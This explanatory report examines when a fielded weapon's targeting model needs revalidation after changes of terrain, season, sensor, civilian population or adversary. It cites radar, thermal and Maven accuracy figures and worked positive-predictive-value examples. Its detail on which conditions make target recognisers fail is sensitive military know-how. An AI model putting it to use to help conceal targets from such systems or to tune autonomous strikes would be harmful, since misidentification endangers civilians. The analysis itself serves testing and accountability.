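# When a New Operating Environment Requires Revalidating a Weapon's Targeting Model

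## What does a validation show, and why can it stop being true?

Some weapons carry a targeting model, which is trained software that detects, classifies or selects possible targets from sensor data. Before a military fields such a weapon, it tests the model and the weapon around it, and officials use the results to decide whether troops may use it. The tests are done in particular places, at a particular time of year and against particular vehicles, but wars are often fought somewhere else. Revalidation means new testing, followed by a new decision to allow use, after the system or its conditions have changed. It is hard to say which changes require it.

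Suppose an army buys a small munition that circles over an area for half an hour, looks down through a camera and dives on armoured vehicles. The developer trained the munition's targeting model on pictures of summer farmland, and the army tested it over summer farmland.

### From image to engagement

The camera delivers several frames a second. In each frame the model draws boxes around objects and gives each box a score between 0 and 1 for the label "armoured vehicle". Other software compares the score with a threshold, say 0.8. If an object's score stays above the threshold for enough frames in a row, the munition locks on and dives. Nobody looks at the picture after launch, so whether the munition attacks depends on those scores.

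The model learned what a tank looks like from training data, a large set of labelled pictures, rather than from rules written by a programmer. An algorithm adjusted the model's parameters until its outputs matched the labels. The visual patterns the finished model relies on depend on those pictures, and reading the code will not reveal them. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that brakes for anything of a certain shade of red, because that shade was enough to pick out stop signs in training. The munition's model may similarly depend on a dark hull against bright wheat, and nobody would notice this over summer farmland.

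Testers need pictures the model did not learn from to find out how well it works. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational testing of AI-enabled systems, separates four sets of data. Developers use training data to fit the model and "validation data" to tune it, though this step does not validate a weapon. Test data are used to measure the finished model. Testers keep the independent test data, which developers never see. The manual allows the ordinary test data to come from the same population as the training data, but the independent set must also contain examples unlike the training data.

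Developers commonly set aside between 10 and 30 percent of their data for testing, according to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025). If the munition's developer sets aside a fifth of its farmland pictures, a good score on them shows that the model did not simply memorise the other four fifths. It does not show how well the model would work in snow, because none of the pictures contain any.

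Suppose the army's own test contains 200 armoured vehicles and 1,000 other objects, such as tractors, lorries and farm sheds. The model finds 184 of the armoured vehicles, so its recall, the share of real targets it finds, is 92 percent. It also labels 20 of the other objects as armoured vehicles, so its false alarm rate, the share of non-targets it labels as targets, is 2 percent. Overall accuracy is a poor guide here, because a model that never reported an armoured vehicle would still be right about 1,000 of the 1,200 objects.

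A missed target leaves an enemy tank in the fight, while a false alarm can end with the weapon diving on a tractor and its driver, an unintended engagement under DoD Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. The army can trade one error against the other by moving the threshold. A lower threshold catches more tanks but also more tractors. The Department of Defense uses a hypothetical chemical-attack detector to illustrate the danger of reducing only one kind of error. If the contractor's reward depends on catching every attack, training will drive up false alarms until troops can no longer use the device.

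### Built as specified, or fit for use

Engineers distinguish verification, which checks whether a system meets its specification, from validation. For autonomous systems, the Department of Defense defines validation as assessing whether the system meets the user's operational need "in the most realistic environment achievable".

Suppose the contract for a munition requires at least 90 percent recall and at most 3 percent false alarms on pictures of summer farmland. If the munition achieves 92 percent recall and 2 percent false alarms, it passes verification. To validate it, the army must also show that it finds armour for the brigade that will launch it, on the ground where the brigade expects to fight, when enemy crews are trying to hide. If the brigade is then sent to the same fields in January, the verification still holds because the munition still meets its contract. But the validation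 no longer covers what the brigade needs, which is to find armour in winter rather than summer.

The Department of Defense applies the same distinction to data. Verifying a dataset means checking such things as whether the labels are correct and whether there are enough pictures. Validating it means checking whether the pictures cover the intended mission and represent it fairly. A perfectly labelled archive of July photographs can pass verification but fail validation for a winter campaign.

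### A result with conditions attached

A test result is thus a claim about a system in stated conditions. It can stop holding even if the code stays the same, because the conditions can change. This is counterintuitive because software does not wear out.

*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that the conditions of use are part of the claim itself, so extending the claim to new conditions requires new evidence. The paper makes a conceptual argument about self-driving cars and reports no new measurements, but its reasoning applies to weapons without much change. It also gives a reason not to accept a good combat record in place of a new test. Counts of incidents are weak evidence because nobody can turn a count into a rate without knowing how many chances to fail a system had, and under what conditions. A record of twenty destroyed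 tanks gives little information about the tanks that the munition flew over and missed, and if all twenty stood in wheat, it gives none about how the munition performs in snow.

*Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026) measured how much a test result can change when the software does not. It compared three days of road tests of the same version of a self-driving system. The first day's performance estimate was off by 4.21 percent for the second day's conditions and by 6.49 percent for the third's. Recalibrating the first day's results to the later days' mix of traffic situations reduced the errors to about 0.63 and 0.97 percent. The paper calls these results preliminary. The errors before recalibration were modest, but conditions also change much less between days of road testing than between July and January. This kind of recalibration requires the original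 test to include some examples of the new conditions. The army can give more weight to the few cloudy pictures in its summer test, but that test has no pictures of snow to reweight.

Soldiers have always used weapons for purposes beyond the original one, often successfully. The Department of Defense gives the example of the GBU-12 laser-guided bomb, which was designed for static targets such as buildings. When aircrews needed to hit moving vehicles, they worked out techniques for doing so with the same bomb, and they could watch the results and correct themselves. An autonomous weapon has no operator continuously in control who can adapt this way, so testers must show that the new use works. The Department of Defense's manual therefore requires a test strategy to include a plan for noticing changes in the weapon's design or environment that may require more operational testing.

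### The operating envelope

When a result holds only under certain conditions, someone has to specify them. The operating envelope is the stated set of conditions under which a system has been tested and may be used. Engineers in aviation and road transport call it the operational design domain. For the munition, the envelope might be May to September, daylight, visibility above five kilometres, open cropland, camera type A, and uncamouflaged vehicles of six listed types, viewed from 300 to 1,000 metres away.

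A short list of limits is usually enough for an aircraft or a gun, because performance changes smoothly within those limits and physics predicts most of the exceptions, such as the abrupt changes an aircraft undergoes near the speed of sound. The Department of Defense warns that in trained models, small changes in input can produce sudden large changes in output, that poor performance may be scattered throughout the range of conditions instead of at its edges, and that in most cases no theory predicts where it will occur. A model that performs well at 300 and 1,000 metres may therefore still perform poorly at 600.

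*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a traffic-sign detector built for Europe. A Chinese sign lies outside its envelope. A rare European sign lies inside the envelope, but the training pictures barely cover it. A third sign may appear in the data, but the model may still miss it because of how the developers tuned the training. The munition can fail in the same three ways. It may meet snow, one of the six listed vehicle types of which the developer had only a dozen pictures, or a common tank that the model, for no visible reason, never learned to recognise. Only the snow is a change of environment; the other two cases are gaps in the original validation, which a new theatre may expose by making a rare case common.

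Hodge and colleagues stress that the safety guarantees hold only inside the envelope, and that in a complex environment it is not simple to know when a system has left it. For example, if the envelope lists "open cropland", it is unclear whether a half-flooded rice field counts.

### Three kinds of distribution shift

Researchers describe the gap between test and use statistically. If *x* is the picture and *y* is the truth about the object in it, target or not, then a body of data has a joint distribution p(*x*, *y*), which gives the probability of each combination. A distribution shift is any difference between the joint distribution in the data used to develop the model and the one in the data it processes in use. The joint distribution equals p(*x*)·p(*y*|*x*), where p(*x*) is how often each picture occurs and p(*y*|*x*) is how likely a given picture is to show a target. It also equals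 p(*y*)·p(*x*|*y*), where p(*y*) is the mix of targets and other objects and p(*x*|*y*) is how each kind looks in pictures. The three main kinds of shift differ in which of these parts changes.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(*x*), changes while p(*y*|*x*) stays the same. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vision model that developers trained on daytime images and then used at night. Snow causes the same kind of shift for the munition, because a tank in snow is still a tank, but the model has never had to tell one from a snow-covered barn. A worn camera mount that blurs the picture also shifts the inputs, even if the landscape hasn't changed.

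In label shift, also known as prior probability shift, the mix of objects, p(*y*), changes while the appearance of each kind of object, p(*x*|*y*), stays the same. The army's test had five other objects for every armoured vehicle. The same fields, in the same light and with the same kinds of tractor and lorry, might instead have fifty for every armoured vehicle. Each object would look as it did before and the model's two error rates would not change, but a much larger share of the weapon's dives would be at the wrong objects.

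Concept shift is a change in p(*y*|*x*), the probability that something with appearance *x* belongs to class *y*. Suppose that during the test only the enemy drove a certain tracked carrier. A year later, an allied force has captured dozens of them and drives them across the same fields. The pictures are identical, and the model may still correctly identify an armoured vehicle in each one, but the assumption that such a vehicle is a target no longer holds. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023), a study of methods that estimate how common a class is in new data, ranks this as the hardest shift for any learning system, because the change happens outside the data the system learns from. No number of new pictures will reveal the change, so someone has to know who owns the carriers.

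In war, these kinds of shift occur together. In winter, snow covers the fields, the tractors are gone, and tank crews have reason to put up white netting. Identifying the causes would help, because the remedies differ. If only the mix has changed, and the army knows the new mix, it can adjust the model's scores by Bayes' theorem, a standard correction described in *Shift Happens* (2021). That correction does not help a model that cannot detect tanks in snow. But under the assumptions of *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023), data alone cannot distinguish covariate shift from a changed mix. An analyst would then need outside knowledge of the theatre, or new pictures with reliable labels.

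### One strange picture or a changed theatre

Revalidation depends on whether a whole theatre differs so much that the test evidence no longer applies. Testers and commanders have to answer this question before deployment or during a campaign. People often confuse it with the question of whether a single picture is unlike the training data, which software has to answer in a fraction of a second during flight.

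*Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) makes a matching distinction between sample-level detection, which scores each image by itself, and window-level detection, which uses a statistical test to compare a batch of images with reference data. The researchers trained a classifier on one collection of remote sensing images, used two other collections as the shifted data, and evaluated the two kinds of detection with different measures. *Failing Loudly* (2018) had already observed that with only one example from the new data, detecting a shift reduces to detecting an anomaly.

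Whether a single picture is unusual and whether the validation still holds are separate questions. In summer farmland, the munition may see a burnt-out tank on its side that looks like nothing in its training data. An onboard monitor should break off the attack, but the validation for summer farmland still holds. Conversely, in the fields with fifty other vehicles per tank, each picture is ordinary. A monitor that checks pictures one at a time will raise no alarm during the whole campaign, although the evidence on which the army approved the weapon no longer describes how it will perform there.

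A batch test can show that January's pictures differ from July's, but not whether the difference harms recognition. In the road tests of *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation*, a detectable shift in conditions did not necessarily bring an equally large change in every measure of performance. The army cannot rely on the model's own confidence scores to measure the harm either. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) finds that averaging a radar detector's confidence on unlabelled data tends to overestimate its performance under distribution shift. The paper proposes a better estimate, which compares the detector's outputs with the mix of targets and clutter in the training data. The training mix seems least reliable as a reference where the mix in the new environment is different.

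So a detector can give the army a reason to test again, but it cannot replace the test. To learn the munition's January error rates, someone has to fly it over snow, with tanks and tractors in known positions, and count its errors.

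## How much do terrain, season and sensor changes degrade target recognition?

Of the changes measured in public research, a new scene or a new viewing angle degrades target recognition the most. Either can reduce a recogniser's accuracy from 96 percent to below 50 percent. A change of radar band reduces accuracy much less, and winter does not always make detection harder. The causes are largely physical, and they differ between ordinary cameras, thermal cameras and radar.

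### Why the same tank looks different

An ordinary camera records reflected light, so a model has to pick out a vehicle by its contrast with the background. A green tank stands out against ripe wheat but almost disappears against a hedge. In winter it may be the darkest object in a snowy field, or be covered in snow itself if it has stood there overnight. Recognition also depends on resolution. A tank seven metres long spans 70 pixels when each pixel covers ten centimetres of ground, but only 23 when each covers thirty. A replacement camera with a coarser sensor, or the old camera flown higher, can therefore fail to resolve the gun barrel that distinguished a tank from a digger.

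A thermal camera records the heat that objects give off. *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026) lists the factors that shape a thermal image: engine heat, reflections, how long each material holds its warmth, and the weather of the preceding hours. A parked vehicle and the soil around it warm and cool at different speeds, so a hull that is brighter than the ground at midday may be darker than the ground before dawn. When the two reach the same temperature in between, the vehicle nearly disappears from the image. Starting the engine changes the vehicle's appearance again.

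Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) builds an image by combining the echoes that a moving radar receives along its flight path. It works at night and through cloud, but a new theatre can still change how a vehicle appears in the image. A vehicle shows up as a shadow and a few bright points where metal corners reflect the signal straight back. Even a fairly small change in viewing direction may alter which points dominate, according to *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a review of the field. Trees and buildings can also block the signal or add their own echoes to the vehicle's.

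### Standard and extended operating conditions

Radar engineers began to sort these changes systematically in the 1990s, when the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, and the US Air Force's research laboratory ran a programme called MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition). Engineers divide the conditions that alter a radar image into three groups. Sensor conditions include the radar's frequency, resolution and viewing angle. Target conditions include the vehicle's version, attached equipment and turret direction. Environment conditions include the ground the vehicle stands on and anything that hides it. The scheme applies equally well to a munition with a camera. A new lens is a sensor change, added armour on a tank is a target change, and snow is an environment change.

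MSTAR's public radar images show ten types of military vehicle. *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer* (2023) defines standard operating conditions as those in which the test set contains the same individual vehicles in the same configuration as the training set, seen from somewhat different angles. Under extended operating conditions, the two sets differ substantially, for instance in vehicle version, moving parts or depression angle, which is how steeply the radar looks down. The usual test under standard conditions uses training images taken at a depression angle of 17 degrees and test images taken at 15 degrees.

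The MSTAR programme's engineers expected changed conditions to cause trouble. Keydel, Lee and Moore (1996) pointed out in *MSTAR extended operating conditions* that recognisers that compare a target with measured examples are limited to the situations in their reference data. MSTAR was meant to avoid this limit, and the need to retrain the software, by computing what a vehicle should look like in a new situation. Many later researchers instead used MSTAR's images to train neural networks, and learning from examples brings the limit back.

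These networks score about 99 percent on the standard test, and for a long time their results on the extended tests also looked reassuring. *When Deep Learning Meets Multi-Task Learning in SAR ATR* (2023) reports that a network trained on radar images taken at 17 degrees was still more than 94 percent accurate when tested on four vehicle types at 30 degrees. It did worst on the T-72 tank, which the paper attributes to changes in both the angle and the individual tank. Worrell, Parker and Bryant had already reported in the 1990s that the radar signatures of some vehicles of the same type differ enough to make recognition difficult.

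A loss of about five points for a thirteen-degree change in angle would be tolerable. However, *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) notes that most of the public MSTAR images come from the same grassy site, with the vehicle in the centre of the frame. The extended tests change the angle or the vehicle but not the site. Researchers have also devised more than fifty test configurations from these data, and *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (2020) says this variety prevents direct comparison between methods.

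### The Air Force and Maven cases

In December 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, an Air Force intelligence official, described experimental target-recognition software that performed poorly after its sensor changed. The software first searched for a single surface-to-surface missile in images taken at a slant. It then searched for several missiles in images from another sensor, which looked almost straight down. Simpson put its accuracy at about 25 percent, according to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. He was more troubled that the software's confidence implied 90 percent accuracy, and he blamed the training data.

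This is a general's spoken account, and Simpson didn't say how many test pictures were used or define accuracy. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so nobody can say which change made recognition worse. The point about confidence is more useful, because the munition described earlier dives when a score stays above 0.8, and a recogniser like the one Simpson described could repeatedly pass that threshold while being wrong.

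Project Maven is the Pentagon's programme for finding objects in drone and satellite pictures. According to Bloomberg figures, which the Kyiv Independent relayed in 2024, soldiers correctly identify tanks in various kinds of imagery 84 percent of the time, and Maven about 60 percent. In snow, Maven's figure fell to 30 percent. The figures don't include soldiers' performance in snow, which may have made the task harder for them too, so they don't support the common comparison between soldiers and software in winter. They also leave out false alarms, which matter at least as much for a weapon.

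*Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Katrina Manson's 2026 book on Maven, reports that models that succeeded 70 percent of the time in Afghanistan succeeded only 30 percent of the time in the Philippines, where people appeared against green jungle instead of dusty ground. In Ukraine, the models had trouble with snow and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. Long after Maven arrived there, it still produced ten wrong detections per square kilometre. Its users could tolerate many false alarms because they could discard them. At the same rate, a munition that searched five square kilometres would find fifty wrong objects to dive on, with nobody to reject them.

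Maven also performed poorly in its first deployment, in Somalia, where more than half of its detections were wrong, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026). A low score in a new place is therefore weak evidence that the move hurt performance, unless it is reported with a score from the old place, measured in the same way. The Philippine comparison comes closer to providing both scores than the snow figure does, though neither account describes how the testers counted a success.

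### Regions and years in satellite images

Civilian researchers publish their test sets, so outsiders can check what changed. *WILDS* (2020) is a collection of tests for distribution shift. In one of them, FMoW-WILDS, a model sorts satellite images into 62 types of building or land use. The training set has 76,863 images from 2002 to 2013, and the test set has 22,108 from 2016 to 2018. Researchers can score a model by its average accuracy or by its accuracy in the worst of five world regions.

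In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), recognisers generally did worst on pictures from Africa. Africa had few training pictures, but Oceania had even fewer, so a shortage of local pictures cannot be the whole explanation. The choice of score matters to an army because a recogniser can have a respectable worldwide average and still do badly in the region where a brigade has to fight.

Even a region may be too large a unit. *OT on the Map* (2026) replaced the continents in these data with 25 countries or smaller regions because conditions within a continent varied so much. It also kept only pictures from 2016 and 2017 to limit the effect of time. An operating envelope that listed only "Europe" would apply one test result to both Finnish forest and Sicilian scrub. But classifying airports and farmland differs from finding tanks, so the benchmark is more useful for designing a weapon's test than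 for predicting how much recognition will degrade.

### Which radar changes cost most

The best public comparison of different changes is by Liu and colleagues at China's National University of Defense Technology. They flew a drone with a radar over 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene, at four depression angles and in two frequency bands. They then trained ten networks to identify the vehicle type, changing one condition at a time between training and test. The table gives the accuracy of the best network in each test.

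| Change between training and test | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (random split of all pictures) | 96.4% |
| Frequency band, X to Ku | 89.2% |
| Polarisation, the orientation of the radar waves | 84.6% |
| Depression angle, 15° to 30° | 63.2% |
| Depression angle, 15° to 45° | 45.1% |
| Depression angle, 15° to 60° | 21.3% |
| Scene, open ground to city, factory and woodland | 33.6% |
| Side of the vehicle, one 60° sector to all others | 29.0% |

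Switching to a new frequency band lowered recognition by seven points, while viewing targets from a steeper angle with the same radar lowered it by between 33 and 75. An army that requires new tests when it replaces a radar, but not when its aircraft change their usual height or approach, may be guarding against the smaller problem. However, some of the loss could come from smaller training sets, since the networks had about 68,000 training images in the unchanged test and between 18,000 and 28,000 in the others.

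*How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) largely rules out a small training set as the reason accuracy fell when the scene changed. A network trained on the smaller set scored 96.8 percent on unused pictures of the familiar scenes and 22.8 percent on the new ones, so the set was large enough for the scenes it covered.

Shaya also measured how far such networks recognise the background instead of the vehicle. When a blank square replaced the vehicle in every MSTAR picture, in both training and testing, a network still named the right vehicle 73.3 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing, evidently because each type had distinctive surroundings in the data. In the newer Chinese data, the figure was 63.3 percent, compared with 2.5 percent for guessing. Researchers had warned of this weakness in MSTAR by 2005. It is a reason to discount the 94 percent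 at 30 degrees, since the familiar field may have helped the network.

The background caused some of the network's errors in new scenes. Accuracy there rose from 22.8 to 30.8 percent when Shaya removed everything outside a square around the vehicle. The same change gave 94.7 percent in familiar scenes, so the background is only a small part of the problem. Nearby walls and trees also change the radar image of the vehicle itself, and the square still contained some ground. A developer who trained a model not to rely on the background would still have to test it in new scenes.

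To isolate the effect of angle, Shaya gave every network the same number of pictures, 230 of each vehicle type. Networks trained at a single angle were 83 to 89 percent accurate at that angle. Their accuracy averaged 57 percent at a gap of 15 degrees, 39 percent at 30 degrees and 26 percent at 45 degrees. Dividing the same number of pictures among more angles did not help. The drop in accuracy also varied between equal gaps. A network trained at 30 degrees scored 71 percent at 45, while one trained at 45 scored only 42 percent at 60. A rule such as "valid within 15 degrees of the tested angle" would therefore be too generous for steep views. The effect of a 5-degree difference can't be determined from these data, which come in steps of 15 degrees.

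Gaps in the training data reduced accuracy further when they affected only some vehicle types. In one experiment, 30 types had training pictures at the test angle and 10 did not. At a gap of 45 degrees, accuracy on those ten was 9.0 percent, compared with 22.4 percent when no type had pictures at that angle. The network misidentified 89.5 percent of the pictures of those ten as one of the other 30 types. This is dangerous in a weapon because results for the well-covered vehicles look good and the errors are reported as known vehicles. Shaya proposes that the system, which knows its viewing angle, compare that angle with the training data for each candidate vehicle and refer the picture to an analyst when the gap is large. A munition with no analyst would have to break off the attack.

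### Thermal cameras and drones

Changes in viewpoint also degrade recognition in images from aircraft cameras. *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025), a survey, reports that two widely used detectors lost 50 and 30 percent of their performance when researchers moved them from ground-level photographs to aerial ones. However, people appear tiny in aerial photographs and would be harder to find even for a detector trained on such images. To measure the effect of unfamiliarity alone, researchers need to compare a model trained on data from the new environment with one that was not, testing both on the same new images.

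Eker and colleagues, at the Dutch research organisation TNO, did this for thermal cameras. They trained a vehicle detector on three collections of drone pictures, mostly taken from heights of 40 to 120 metres. They measured its mean average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that is higher when a detector finds more of the vehicles, places its boxes more accurately and makes fewer false detections. The detector scored 63.3 on pictures from the same collections that were not used in training. It scored 50.8 on a new collection with a similar viewpoint, and 25.6 on one taken from 5 to 20 metres with a different viewing geometry.

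Adding real thermal pictures from each new collection to the training data raised the scores to 67.5 on the similar collection and 52.3 on the different one. Unfamiliarity had therefore lowered the detector's score by about a quarter on the similar collection and half on the different one. The second improvement took about a thousand local training pictures, and performance on the original collections did not suffer. This is encouraging for an army that can collect and label pictures in the new theatre before it fights there, though a retrained model is a new model and needs its own test.

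An army may have only ordinary photographs of the new theatre. Eker and colleagues found that even greyscale versions of these raised the score from 25.6 to 33.7 in the harder collection. Greyscale photographs contain no information about heat, so part of the original loss must have come from unfamiliar scenery, sizes and viewpoints. Using generative software to turn the photographs into imitation thermal images raised the score to as much as 40.6. That was still almost 12 points below training with real thermal images, because a photograph does not show which engines are warm.

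### Snow, fog and bare trees

The effect of season is difficult to isolate because traffic, light and weather change with it. In *Beyond Clear Skies*, Lenhard, Weinmann and Koch (2026) avoided this problem by using a game engine to test how well cameras detect small drones in cities, rendering the same scenes and flight paths in clear and bad weather. The share of drones that common detectors missed rose by 15.8 percentage points in simulated snow and by 12.7 points in simulated fog. Neither added many false detections, whereas falling leaves did, with little effect on overall accuracy.

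Real recordings from two fixed cameras gave a less clear result. At one site the detector missed 31.3 percent of the drones in summer and 20.8 percent in winter. At the other it missed 7.6 percent in summer and 2.5 percent in winter, but wrong detections rose from 1.0 to 5.4 percent of all its detections. Trees stood behind the drones, and bare branches probably conceal less than leaves do. The detector's training data also seem to have included some winter scenes. An envelope that specifies only "summer" or "winter" does not distinguish snow in the air from a winter landscape.

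If the results for these drones carried over to tanks, the munition might find more tanks in a leafless wood in January than in July, and fewer in a snowstorm. It could also miss fewer tanks but dive on more wrong objects. A single accuracy figure for winter would not show these differences.

### Do large pretrained models narrow the gap?

Developers now often take a large model pretrained on many images and adapt it with a smaller set of their own, hoping that the broad pretraining will help it handle unfamiliar conditions. For radar, this works for some changes. Liu and colleagues compared SARATR-X, pretrained on about 180,000 radar images, with a network of the same design that lacked the radar pretraining. After the change of frequency band, SARATR-X scored 89.2 percent and the other network 70.7 percent. After the change of scene, they scored 19.5 and 15.8 percent, both close to useless.

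Shaya retested SARATR-X, a radar model, against ConvNeXt, a network pretrained on ordinary photographs. In new scenes, SARATR-X scored 16.8 percent and ConvNeXt 22.8, whereas Liu and colleagues had found a small advantage for SARATR-X. The ranking seems to depend on details of training. Both networks scored 99.1 percent on the standard MSTAR test, but with the vehicle blanked out, SARATR-X scored 79.2 percent and ConvNeXt 73.3, so SARATR-X relied more on the background. Shaya suggests, but has not tested, that pretraining made SARATR-X good at representing the texture of terrain. A buyer who compared only the standard scores would have no reason to suspect a difference.

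Eker and colleagues also built their thermal detector on a large pretrained vision model, DINOv2, and it still lost half of its attainable score when the viewpoint changed. They did not test a version without pretraining, so DINOv2 may have prevented a larger loss. These experiments cover only a few models and ways of adapting them. An army cannot use them to justify waiving a test because a supplier has moved to a larger model.

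### When several changes come together

A brigade that moves from summer farmland to winter hills faces snow, new viewing angles and perhaps a different camera at once. Suppose that with snow alone, its munition would find three quarters of the tanks it used to find, and that the same would be true with the new angle alone. If the two effects were independent, together they would reduce the share to about 56 percent. The munition would find more than that if both changes made it miss the same tanks, and fewer if the model relied on a tank's outline when snow hid its colour and the new angle distorted that outline.

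Public experiments do not show which of these is typical. Liu and colleagues varied one condition at a time. The Air Force test and the harder of the two thermal collections each varied several conditions without separating their effects. Lenhard and colleagues combined rain with fog and found moderate losses, but the fog was light. Shaya's result for missing vehicles is the clearest sign that adding up separately measured losses can mislead. When the training data covered only the other vehicle types at the test angle, accuracy on the missing ones dropped by about 2 points at a gap of 15 degrees but by 13 points at a gap of 45. Testers who have measured snow and angle separately should therefore still fly some tests with both.

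### From public data to fielded weapons

Public tests can overstate or understate the losses a weapon would suffer, because its task and conditions differ from theirs. Liu and colleagues' networks had to tell 40 vehicle types apart, so mistaking one van for another counted as an error. The munition only has to separate armour from everything else, so its losses could be much smaller. But the vehicles in that study were stationary and well apart, nobody tried to conceal them as an enemy would, and most flights were on dry nights with light wind.

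Armed forces also have unpublished images and may combine several sensors, which helps, but Maven had such advantages and still struggled. Training one of its algorithms might take 10,000 labelled images, according to *Point, click, destroy*, and the programme kept about two dozen of its more than 1,500 algorithms for Ukraine. The public figures are best used to decide what to test first, which, at least for radar, means viewpoint and scene before frequency band. They cannot be used to determine a particular weapon's error rates.

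Public measurements are weakest for snow. Lenhard and colleagues had to simulate it because real recordings of drones in bad weather are scarce. *Enhancing Vehicle Detection under Adverse Weather Conditions with Contrastive Learning* (2025) describes the Nordic Vehicle Dataset as footage of ground vehicles shot from drones at several heights, with varying snow and cloud. The dataset was made for research on vehicle detection and traffic, so an army would still need footage of its own armoured vehicles in snow.

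## How do a new population and a new adversary change the errors?

A munition can make far more mistakes in a new place even when the fields, the light and the camera all match those of its test. There may be many more civilian vehicles among the tanks, or fighters may drive the kind of lorry that only farmers drove before. The enemy may also have learned which vehicles the model fails to recognise.

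### The same model with fewer targets

The false alarm rate alone does not tell a commander how many attacks will hit the wrong object. For that, the commander needs the share of flagged objects that are real targets. Statisticians call this the positive predictive value (PPV), and it depends on how common targets are. Let *r* be the recall, *f* the false alarm rate and π the share of targets among all the objects the model examines. Real targets that the model flags make up *r*π of all objects, and non-targets that it flags make up *f*(1 − π), so

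PPV = *r*π / (*r*π + *f*(1 − π)).

Suppose the munition finds 90 percent of tanks and has a false alarm rate of 2 percent. The table shows what happens among 10,000 objects as tanks become rarer.

| Share of objects that are targets | Targets flagged | Non-targets flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 100 | 98% |
| 10% | 900 | 180 | 83% |
| 2% | 180 | 196 | 48% |
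| 1% | 90 | 198 | 31% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 200 | 4% |

The model and its two error rates are the same in every row, but when 1 percent of the objects are tanks, most of the munition's dives would be at tractors, lorries and sheds. The army would have to cut the false alarm rate to about 0.1 percent, a twentieth of what it was, to make 90 percent of the munition's flags correct again. The army could lower the rate by raising the threshold, but then the munition would find fewer tanks.

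The mix of military and civilian vehicles can change even if the brigade stays in place. An evacuated front line may hold mostly military vehicles. A few weeks later, the front may have moved on, families may have returned, and farmers may be out with their machinery.

Doctors have the same problem when they screen for a rare disease. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which 11 teams built software to find early abnormal growths in pictures of the oesophagus. About 12 percent of the test pictures showed such a growth. With the threshold set to find 90 percent of the growths, 32 percent of the best team's flags were right. The organisers then resampled the pictures so that only about one in a hundred showed a growth, which is roughly what doctors see in routine check-ups. The best team's figure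 fell to 3.5 percent, and every other team's was lower. The formula predicts nearly the same drop. A PPV of 32 percent in the first test implies a false alarm rate of about 27 percent, which gives a PPV of about 3 percent when one picture in a hundred shows a growth.

Legal writing sometimes confuses the share of non-targets that a system flags with the share of flagged objects that are not targets. *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) sensibly argues that armed forces should first establish the "rate of false positives" of any software that proposes targets, but its worked examples use the second figure. That figure depends on the mix of targets and non-targets in an area, so an army that established it in one district would have to work it out again for the next.

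Estimating the new mix is difficult. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) notes that detecting a changed mix requires true labels, which are scarce after deployment, but it also mentions methods that need only unlabelled data and the model's known error rates. For the munition, if *q* is the share of objects it flags, then π = (*q* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*). This formula works only if the error rates have not changed. Suppose a new district has no tanks, but a local type of harvester raises the false alarm rate from 2 to 3 percent. The munition would flag 3 percent of objects, and the army would calculate that about 1 percent of all objects were tanks.

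### When the same object means something else

Even a model that identifies every object correctly can select the wrong targets. Wolf distinguishes the fact that makes someone a lawful target from the "proxy features" by which soldiers or software recognise that person. Enemy soldiers are lawful targets because they belong to the enemy's armed forces, and the uniform is a proxy for that membership. The proxy is reliable when both sides make their soldiers wear uniforms and prevent civilians from wearing them. In many modern wars, no single proxy is reliable enough to identify lawful targets.

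Suppose fighters drive nine out of ten pickup trucks seen after dark in one valley, and farmers going to market drive nine out of ten in the next. The model may detect pickups equally well in both valleys, but if it treats every pickup as a target, about 10 percent of its attacks will hit the wrong people in the first valley and about 90 percent in the second. This is concept shift, as with the captured carriers described earlier.

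People's habits also vary between populations. *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI* (Bruun and Bo, 2025) gives the example of a system trained to treat groups of armed men as targets, then used where men carry rifles for hunting or at celebrations. Software might also take prepaid phone cards as a sign of enemy status where migrant workers rely on them, or mistake a religious gathering for a command post. Bruun and Bo, of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, consider the risk of such errors greatest when fighters wear no uniform.

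Combining many weak signs can help, but the combination may not work for a new population either. Wolf discusses Lavender, software that Israel reportedly used to rate Gaza's residents by how likely they were to be militants. The facts are disputed, and he uses the case only as an illustration. The reported signs included frequent changes of phone and address. Civilians who flee bombing could also change both more often, so the war itself could weaken the link between these signs and militancy.

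A blog post from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) warns that if fighters misuse one school bus or ambulance, a system could come to treat all of them as targets. A model whose parameters are fixed before launch could not learn this from a single incident. But the system could still come to treat them all as targets if a developer added the incident to the training data with the label "target", or if a commander widened the list of permitted targets.

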